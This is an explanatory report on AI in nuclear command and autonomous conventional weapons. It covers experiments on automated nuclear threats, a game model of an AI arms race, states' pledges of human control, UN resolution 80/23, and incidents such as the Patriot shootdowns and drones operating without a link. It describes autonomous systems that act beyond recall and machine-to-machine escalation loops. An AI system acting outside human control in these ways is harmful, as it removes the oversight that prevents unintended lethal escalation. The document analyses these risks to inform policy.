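| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
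| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (1.6 points) |

In the first public sample, automation worked as Schelling's theory predicts. People found the automated threat more believable and were less willing to defy it, and the share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. People in the second public sample also found it more believable, but the drop in their willingness to defy it was too uncertain to establish an effect. The MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat, even though they thought it was no more likely to be carried out.

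Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation has been tested. The result is also small in absolute terms, because 9 points in a sample of 117 is a net shift of about ten people. The 2026 article's statement that automated threats "were more credible" fits the two public samples but not the MPs, who are closer to the people who would have to respond.

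Explicit threats also produced a backlash. Members of the public saw Russia as more threatening, were more willing to increase defence spending significantly and were less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. A state that won a crisis this way might face a better-armed opponent a few years later. But automation did not significantly increase this backlash in the first experiment. Schwartz and Horowitz think attitudes had already moved about as far as they could once any explicit threat was made. If so, a leader who has decided to make an explicit threat would provoke little extra hostility by automating it.

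The public thought an automated system much more likely to launch by mistake, while the MPs saw hardly any difference (28.2% against 26.3%), perhaps because they assumed a state would test such a system thoroughly before using it. Fear of accidents could discourage a government from automating, but it can also help the threatening side in brinkmanship, because a target that expects an accident has more reason to give way quickly.

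### Why the trick is hard to perform

The experiments did not test the hardest part of Schelling's trick, which is convincing the opponent that the commitment cannot be reversed. An opponent can see a steering wheel fly out of a window, but not whether a computer program has an off switch. A Russian government that made this threat would have a strong reason to keep a secret override, and NATO would have a strong reason to suspect one. The scenario removed that doubt by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the effect. The opponent must also know that the system exists, so one kept as secret as Perimeter could not have coerced anyone.

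A state that actually gave up control over the launch would also depend on its own sensors. In the Estonian scenario, if radars misidentified a flock of birds as strike aircraft, the system could start a nuclear war that Putin did not want and NATO had not provoked. Putin also could not delay the launch while diplomats finished a deal, unless the system had an override, which would undermine the threat's credibility.

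Even so, the narrowest norm, against AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, matters more than it seems to, because the findings suggest that a leader in a desperate crisis might see a use for such a system. The experiments don't show how a government would react to a real threat, since the participants had nothing at stake when they answered.

### Fear of falling behind

Many governments do not want to automate retaliation or blackmail anyone, and may link AI to their weapons only because a rival might do it first. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. They expect a race for more capable AI to speed up military automation and encourage all sides to cut corners on safety. In the United States, President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional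 commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people in all areas. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet racing in the same way.

AI makes fears of falling behind harder to settle because nobody can count it the way they can count missiles. Two governments may look at the same evidence and each conclude that it is behind the other.

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can lead two cautious states somewhere neither wants to go. Each state chooses whether to link AI to its weapons. Linking makes its forces faster, which gains it 1 and costs its rival 1. But each linked state also adds a risk *p* of an accidental war that would cost both sides 500. If both link, the gains cancel and only the risk remains. The expected results are:

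- **Neither links:** 0 for each state.
- **One links:** 1 − 500*p* for the state that links and −1 − 500*p* for its rival.
- **Both link:** −1,000*p* for each state.

| Accident risk *p* | Neither links | One links: that state | One links: its rival | Both link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0 | +0.25 | −1.75 | −1.5 each |
| 0.0025 | 0 | −0.25 | −2.25 | −2.5 each |

At a risk of 0.0015, a state does better by linking, whatever its rival does. If the rival abstains, linking gives it 0.25 instead of 0. If the rival links, linking too gives it −1.5 instead of −1.75. Both states reason in the same way, so both link and end up at −1.5, although they could have had 0 if neither had linked. This happens because each state counts only its own loss from the accident it risks, and leaves out the 500 that its rival would lose.

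At a risk of 0.0025, linking makes a state worse off by 0.25 whatever its rival does. Both abstain without any agreement.

The incentive switches at *p* = 0.002, where a state's own expected loss from an accident (500 × 0.002) equals its gain of 1 from making a link. Above that level, fear of an accident is enough to deter states, and a norm would only confirm what they do anyway. Below it, each state has a reason to make a link even though every link does harm overall, so a norm is most needed there.

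Within that range, the norm does the most good just below the threshold. At a risk of 0.0019, two linked states lose 1.9 each, while a state that cheats on an agreement gains only 0.05. At 0.0005, they lose 0.5 each, and cheating gains 0.75. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep on the more dangerous links. It is easier still if the states face the same choice every year and can see what the other does. At a risk of 0.0015, a state that broke the agreement would gain 0.25 in the first year, then lose 1.5 a year once its rival also linked. The prospect of that loss does not deter cheating if neither state can see what the other has done.

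### When states misjudge the risk

States act on their own estimates of the risk of an accident, which may be far from the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 0.0025 but both governments think it is 0.0015. Both will link AI to their weapons, expecting to lose 1.5 each, and will actually lose 2.5. In that case, better evidence about accidents would stop them without a treaty or inspections. Suppose instead that only one government is too optimistic. It links alone and loses 0.25, while its more careful rival is still exposed to an accident in the other's system and loses 2.25.

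There are reasons to expect errors of this kind. No government can measure such a small risk by testing, and the officials who judge it may get their information from the people who built the system. The MPs surveyed saw almost no extra danger of accidents in an AI that launches by itself, but this is only weak evidence of such errors, because they were judging a Russian system and few of them would ever advise on a British one.

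States also differ in how much they would gain from linking. If a state fears that a surprise attack could destroy its ability to retaliate, linking might be worth 3 to it instead of 1. It would then link at any risk below 0.006, including risks that would deter a more secure rival. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Warning such a state may not be enough, because it may already know the danger and accept it. Giving it another way to be sure of retaliating, such as submarines or mobile command posts, would reduce what it gains from linking.

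The game leaves out links between AI and weapons that make both sides safer. It assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which is reasonable for speed in an attack but less so for assured retaliation. If two rivals both know that they could retaliate after a first strike, neither has to hurry, and both may be better off. Some uses of AI in early warning may also lower the risk of accidents. Competition to adopt those uses does no harm, but a norm against them would. The game fits best where AI shortens the time between a warning and a launch, because a state then gains most from being ahead of its rival and both sides lose most if the AI is wrong.

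## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

A government that fears its rival will automate first has good reason to want the rival to promise not to. Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Their wording varies most on the uses of AI that militaries find attractive.

### From a commission's advice to seven statements

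An early proposal for such a promise came in 2021 from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it on the technology. The commission recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to talk separately with Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis.

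In June 2022, Britain's defence ministry promised to keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. Two months later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a fuller promise to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, and commits its other members to do without nuclear weapons. The three allies promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. In October 2022, the Pentagon made nearly the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human "in the loop", and covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

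The State Department included this wording in its original 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but Kimball points out that the published version leaves it out. The wording returned in the closing document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, and Pakistan endorsed that document along with the three allies.

Biden and Xi used narrower wording when they met in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed only that people must stay in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only promise on the Arms Control Association's list that two rivals made together.

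Other governments followed with their own statements. Pakistan told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. China wrote in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

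In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the Trump administration promised that a human would always be in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. Russia's government wrote in its own report that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, and called this approach "an immutable constant".

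Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make promises about how it controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders, and the law is no evidence that North Korea has built a machine to launch its missiles. Even so, the law is hard to reconcile with a promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

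### What each wording allows

To compare the promises, suppose that a satellite detects what look like missile launches. An AI system analyses the data, reports an attack and recommends a prepared strike, and no analyst checks its work. The president reads and approves the recommendation. A second AI system, which nobody can check or stop, then adjusts the targets and sends the launch order to missiles that need no crew.

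The table covers a hypothetical case in which a person decides to use nuclear weapons but nobody is involved in the steps before or after. It shows how each promise would apply to those steps on a plain reading. No government has published an interpretation detailed enough to settle the doubtful cases.

| Promise or proposal | AI alone reports the attack and recommends a strike | AI alone adjusts the targets and sends the order |
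|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2021 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Britain, June 2022 | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| United States, October 2022 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pakistan, to the UN | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" |
| China, 2025 | Probably allowed | Unclear |
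| India, 2026 | Probably allowed | Probably ruled out |
| United States, 2026 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Russia, 2026 | Depends on "decisive" | Depends on "decisive" |

The Biden–Xi wording allows the whole arrangement, because the president made the decision. The August 2022 wording rules it out, because "informing" covers the warning and the advice, and "executing" covers everything between the president's approval and the launch. Pakistan accepted the same wording at the 2024 summit, so its position is stricter than its row in the table suggests.

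India's promise concerns "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which is broader than decisions to use them. If India means this literally, its promise covers some of the steps that lead up to nuclear use, such as changing a target, putting missiles on alert or threatening to launch them. The other statements mostly leave these steps out. But India's promise probably does not cover an AI system that only gives information or advice.

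China's wording is hard to apply because its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions. The launch in the example was authorised, but the president had no independent way of knowing whether the attack was real.

The American promise also changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The earlier version required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 version drops that phrase and requires a human in the loop for informing and executing them. If software performed six steps between the satellite and the president, the earlier wording would require a person at every critical step, while one officer somewhere along the way might satisfy the later wording. But the later wording also doesn't allow a step to be exempted as uncritical. The change may just be careless drafting, since the Trump administration had joined Britain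 and France in repeating the 2022 wording only seven months earlier.

A president could also approve responses in peacetime and have AI launch them when an attack came, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest in their proposal for an American Dead Hand. A government could argue that this satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because a human made the decision, even if years earlier. Most people would probably consider that a breach, but the statement doesn't specify when the human must decide. The American promises are clearer because they also require a human in the loop when the decision is carried out.

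Even the strictest wording is easy to satisfy on paper. If the example included an analyst with thirty seconds to press "confirm", a government could claim that a human was involved in the warning. The analyst's ability to notice an error would depend on training, time and access to the original sensor data, none of which the promises mention. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) makes this criticism of the Biden–Xi statement. It proposes that leaders at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

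### Promising a result instead

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest another kind of promise. States would agree that AI must not raise the risk of nuclear use, and then set a limit on that risk, such as a less than 1 in 10 million chance of an accidental launch per year. Each state could choose its own mix of people and machines as long as it stayed under the limit. They model the proposal on the regulation of nuclear power stations. In 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

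Engineers estimate such risks by following a fault through every safeguard that could stop it. With invented numbers, suppose that an AI warning system has a 1 in 100 chance per year of inventing an attack. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 such errors, operators miss 1 in 10 of those that remain, and a leader who receives the false report launches 1 time in 100. The annual risk from this one fault is then:

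0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

If the operators come to trust the system and stop catching errors, the risk rises tenfold, to 1 in a million. That increase would break a promise to keep the risk at its earlier level, but not a promise to keep humans in the loop, because they are there in both cases.

But nobody knows the real numbers. Simple multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and a crisis could weaken several of them at once. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or too high even at its lowest. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. They are probably right, but that makes their proposal more useful to a state examining its own systems than as a commitment that a rival could rely on.

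### Russia's objection to "meaningful human control"

Russia accepts that people must control weapons that use AI, and considers the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. But it objects to writing particular descriptions of that control into international agreements. In a comment on a UN resolution about military AI, it rejected "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "forms and degree of human involvement". It also rejected technical standards such as reliability and explainability. It said international law does not clearly define any of these terms.

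The complaint has some merit. An officer might be able to stop a launch but unable to tell whether the warning is false. A treaty that requires "meaningful" control would leave unclear whether that officer has enough of it, so a state that signed could be accused of breaking a rule it never agreed to.

But Russia's own wording is no more precise. A "decisive role" for a person could mean approving every step or only turning the system on. The vagueness also suits Russia, because no other government can show that Russia has broken its promise. Russia voted against a resolution that called for negotiating definitions, which suggests that the missing definitions are not the only problem.

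### Resolution 80/23

Mexico initiated the resolution. It began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the resolution was the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is only two pages long. In its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly:

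1. demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, with or without AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone;
2. urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily on how they put the policies into practice;
3. calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control;
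4. puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in 2026.

The demand covers whole systems, not just the moment of decision. Both AI systems in the earlier example would violate it, because nobody controlled or oversaw either of them. The first might also violate the second paragraph, since its report prompted the president's decision. None of this is binding, despite the word "demands", and the Assembly asked states to report only as far as their national security allows.

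The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Bjertén and Varella (2025) record in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that Argentina and Burundi had also voted against the draft in the First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament.

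Most of these states had already promised human control, and the preamble cites the statements by China, the United States, France and Britain with approval. They withheld support for different reasons. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits, but repeated the three states' 2022 promise. China gave similar reasons for abstaining, according to RSIS. Pakistan thought the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how states manage their nuclear command and how much they disclose about it.

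Russia objected to the resolution, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records. It thought that nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from the wider strategic balance, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. It also called the resolution premature because governments do not yet agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

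The allies' complaint about benefits is accurate. The preamble describes AI's benefits only for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, and does not mention fewer false alarms or more time for leaders to decide. But other governments shared this concern and did not vote against the resolution. Australia wanted more balance but voted in favour to send a signal about human control. Switzerland also voted in favour, although its delegate said in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it thought the text lacked balance. This omission is therefore a weak explanation for voting against a resolution that supports human control, unless the three allies also disliked what the resolution might lead to.

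RSIS suggests that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how states should behave, and that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid this. The American vote on a broader resolution about military AI supports this reading. The United States backed a similar text in 2024 but opposed the 2025 one, which more than 160 states supported. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. The United States was willing to state its own policy on nuclear weapons and AI but did not want the UN to supervise it.

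Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-armed states, which then "elected to turn their back". Switzerland praised the compromise text as more focused and balanced. But no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, so a stronger one might not have lost any votes among them.

### The conferences and appeals of 2026

The NPT review conference in New York could have turned some of these separate promises into a joint one. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states all belong to the treaty, and members normally adopt a final document by consensus. But the conference ended on 22 May 2026 without one, the third in a row to do so. Kimball reports that the five insisted on removing every passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. On disarmament talks,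 the final draft contained only a call for "constructive dialogue". The promises in the American and Russian reports therefore remain national policies.

In July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, met in Rome for an assembly on AI and nuclear war centred on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. On 16 July they adopted the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace, calling for meaningful human control, longer decision times, reviews of existing safeguards, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The word "reckless" leaves room for some uses of AI, but it would have to be defined before any government could sign such a treaty. The declaration binds no state, because the participants were not negotiating for their governments. The European Leadership Network thinks it gives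 the issue political momentum, and proposes that governments start with voluntary exchanges about human control while a treaty is still far off.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for its 75 member states, none of which has any. At the end of their first review conference, on 4 December 2026, the member states warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons", and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WGAU.

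Supporters of the ban hope to influence the nuclear powers from outside. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and that in the week of the conference France had expanded compensation for people harmed by its tests. The conference may have prompted these steps, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Compensating victims is also much easier for a nuclear power than accepting limits on its command system.

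Mexico has kept up its campaign. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat at the UN, told a forum just before the conference that fast AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis, though he acknowledged that it might also help identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have not agreed on how to apply the Biden–Xi statement, and in July 2026 Kimball was still urging them to start serious talks on nuclear risks. At the NPT conference, the US delegation said it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball thought the offer was too vague to achieve much, and worried that talks among five states with very different forces could become an excuse for inaction. He preferred separate US talks with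 Russia and with China, the format the US commission had recommended for AI five years earlier.

Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about the subject itself. It thinks AI in nuclear command may offer more room for cooperation than most other nuclear or AI issues, and it has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington could accept. It argues that an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, even though AI changes quickly, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. This is plausible for missiles and launch networks, which take decades to replace, but less convincing for the language models that staff use to prepare advice, which can be replaced in an ordinary software update.

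### How firm the consensus is

Nuclear-armed states agree most widely on a narrow principle, that an AI system should not decide by itself to start a nuclear war. Even hostile rivals such as the United States and Russia, or India and Pakistan, have endorsed human control, and none of the seven has publicly defended leaving the decision to a machine. The American promise has also survived a change of president. The Trump administration repeated it in October 2025 and May 2026, even though it opposed international rules on military AI and wanted its own forces to adopt the technology faster.

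Agreement on AI that informs the decision to use nuclear weapons is much weaker. Only the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have accepted wording that clearly covers such AI, and they have not said which actions count as critical.

So far, these states have also given up very little by making their promises, because they have mostly renounced something that hardly any government wants. It is therefore hard to tell how they would behave if they had a strong reason to break their promises, for example if a leader feared a surprise attack on the command system or wanted to make a threat more credible. The votes on resolution 80/23 give some evidence, because the resolution asked for slightly more than the states had already offered, and none of the nine supported it.

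Perry World House writes that governments have made no formal commitment to renounce AI that launches nuclear weapons. That is fair if "formal" means binding under international law, but it understates the political damage of breaking a promise that a president made in public alongside a rival. A state suffers that damage only if others find out, and Saltini and Pan note that there is no simple way to verify these commitments. A government can also revise its policy openly without breaking any agreement, as the United States did when it changed its wording between October 2025 and May 2026.

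## Autonomous conventional weapons: how control is lost and what rules exist

Nuclear-armed states' promises of human control cover only nuclear weapons. Armed forces use conventional weapons far more often and give AI a larger role in them, and a nuclear crisis would probably grow out of conventional fighting. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies and armies have operated a few such systems for decades, mostly to defend ships and bases against missiles, and some of their accidents are well documented.

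### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. The computer classifies what the radar detects and, depending on the setting, either fires by itself or waits for the crew to approve. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had a limited view of the surrounding airspace. They had also trained to react quickly and to trust the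 system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

On 2 April, another battery killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew had to fire. In Scharre's account, nobody had ordered an attack, but the computer was set to fire automatically and did so as soon as the launchers were ready.

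A person approved the shot at the Tornado, while the machine fired at the F/A-18 without approval. In both cases, people relied on a wrong classification that they had little chance to check. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot noticed a radar locking on to him and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements because real targets were so rare, which is also why most nuclear alarms are false.

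More human involvement would not always have helped. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed it was a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly argue that a machine would not have panicked. But the Patriot cases show that a machine can make errors its crew cannot see, and that training people to trust it removes the check they were there to provide.

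### When the link breaks

A person who supervises a weapon remotely needs a working radio link to stop it. In Ukraine, both sides heavily jam each other's signals. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

Engineers responded to jamming with software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Jamming therefore gives an army a strong reason to adopt autonomy even if it does not want to replace human judgement.

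Nobody can call back a drone that continues its attack after losing its link to the pilot. If the pilot selects a truck and then sees children climbing out of it, the pilot can't stop the attack once the link is gone. Designers could make the drone abort whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat it with a jammer, which is the problem the software was meant to solve.

Letting the drone find its own target is a further step. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020 that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had picked their own targets in that mode, or that they had killed anyone. From the ground, an attack by an autonomous drone looks much like one by a piloted drone, so reports of autonomous attacks are hard to confirm. The News International's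 *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions growing alarm about such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

### One operator, many machines

Autonomy also lets one person command many weapons, which is a large part of its appeal to an army short of soldiers. Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones, and each drone reports a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then receives five reports a minute and has 12 seconds for each. If 10% of the reports are wrong and the operator catches half of the errors, the operator will approve attacks on about 15 wrong targets an hour.

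These numbers are invented, but reports from Gaza describe something similar. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a program that rated people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers believed the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

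Lavender was a decision-support system and did not fire weapons itself, so a rule about weapons that attack without human action would not apply to it, even if the officers' account is entirely accurate.

### Machines that react to each other

The other failures can happen to one side alone. A different kind needs two sides, and neither side's equipment has to malfunction. An example from commerce shows how. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of the same biology book. One program always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other always charged 1.2706 times its rival's price, perhaps because the seller did not own a copy and would have to buy one first. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round:

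0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real book reached $23.7 million before anyone noticed.

Two navies could create the same kind of loop if each programmed its patrol drones to answer an approach by moving slightly closer than the other side did, and to answer warning shots with slightly more fire. Each navy can test its own rules, but not how they will interact with an enemy's secret ones. Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but warring states have no shared authority that could impose a similar halt.

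RAND, an American research institute, held a wargame about a crisis in East Asia and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with human players is weak evidence, and there is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons on two sides setting off a battle. This is the most speculative of the four ways to lose control, but it could also spread the fastest.

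### How a conventional incident could reach nuclear forces

Many states use the same satellites, radars, aircraft and headquarters for conventional and nuclear war. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, calls this entanglement. Because of it, a conventional weapon can damage a nuclear force without anyone intending it to.

Tracking submarines is one example. The Pentagon's research agency designed *Sea Hunter*, an uncrewed ship launched in 2016, to follow quiet diesel submarines for months. If similar vessels could follow submarines that carry nuclear missiles, the country that owns the submarines might fear losing its ability to retaliate. A human captain who pursues a submarine is probably following orders, which a government can cancel. An autonomous vessel that has lost contact may keep following because it was programmed to, and its owner could not call it off or easily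 prove that it had tried. A collision would make matters worse. Even crewed submarines from allied countries have collided, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

This route depends on a capability no state is known to have. The ocean is large, sensors detect a quiet submarine only at short range, and following one submarine for a week does not threaten a whole fleet. Trailing mainly threatens states with very few submarines at sea.

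Ukraine has already struck shared sites. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar near Armavir in southern Russia that is used to detect nuclear missiles. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases. Russia had been using those bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they are also part of its nuclear force. Ukraine's security service said some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a preplanned route.

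Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond could be grounds for nuclear use. Both Ukrainian operations arguably met that description, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a strike on a nuclear site does not always lead straight to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and humans had chosen the targets, so Russia had no reason to think that a nuclear first strike was coming. If American or Chinese autonomous weapons hit the other country's warning radars during a war over Taiwan, the country attacked would have to guess whether someone had ordered the strike, and why.

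A weapon that identifies radars by their shape or signal would not distinguish those in a nuclear warning system from others. Its programmers could give it a list of sites to avoid, but states keep some of these sites secret.

### What the law of war already demands

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must take precautions, such as checking the target and calling off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons for legality before using them.

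These duties fall on people and states, so a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether everything it might attack will be a lawful target at the moment it strikes. This is easier for a tank or a warship, which is a military target all day, than for an object whose status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus. An enemy may attack the bus while it carries soldiers, but an attack is illegal once it goes back to carrying only civilians. A weapon launched in the morning to destroy the bus may not find it until the afternoon, when the soldiers may be gone.

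The law of war protects civilians and wounded soldiers but does little to prevent escalation. A nuclear warning radar is a military target, so an attack on it can be lawful and still bring two countries closer to nuclear war.

### The American directive

The most detailed public national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

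Its main safeguard is a review by three senior officials, once before formal development begins and again before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary in charge of research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary in charge of acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that testing has been realistic and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or request instructions from the operator. This rule addresses lost communications more directly than the general law of war does.

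The review has large exceptions. It does not cover weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, or supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery protecting an air base would probably fall under the second exception. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive is department policy, so the defense secretary can change it without Congress's approval. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change, and another passed a year later requires it to report annually until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In early 2026, OpenAI published language from its Pentagon contract that still cited the January 2023 version of the directive.

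### Declarations without the largest powers

In 2023 the United States tried to spread similar principles abroad by launching the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agreed to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train staff against automation bias, and build in ways to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

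A series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) brought in a wider group. At the first, held in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both supported a general call for responsible use. About 60 states endorsed the more specific document of the Seoul summit in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and the sharing of information about national oversight. China and the United States both declined to sign.

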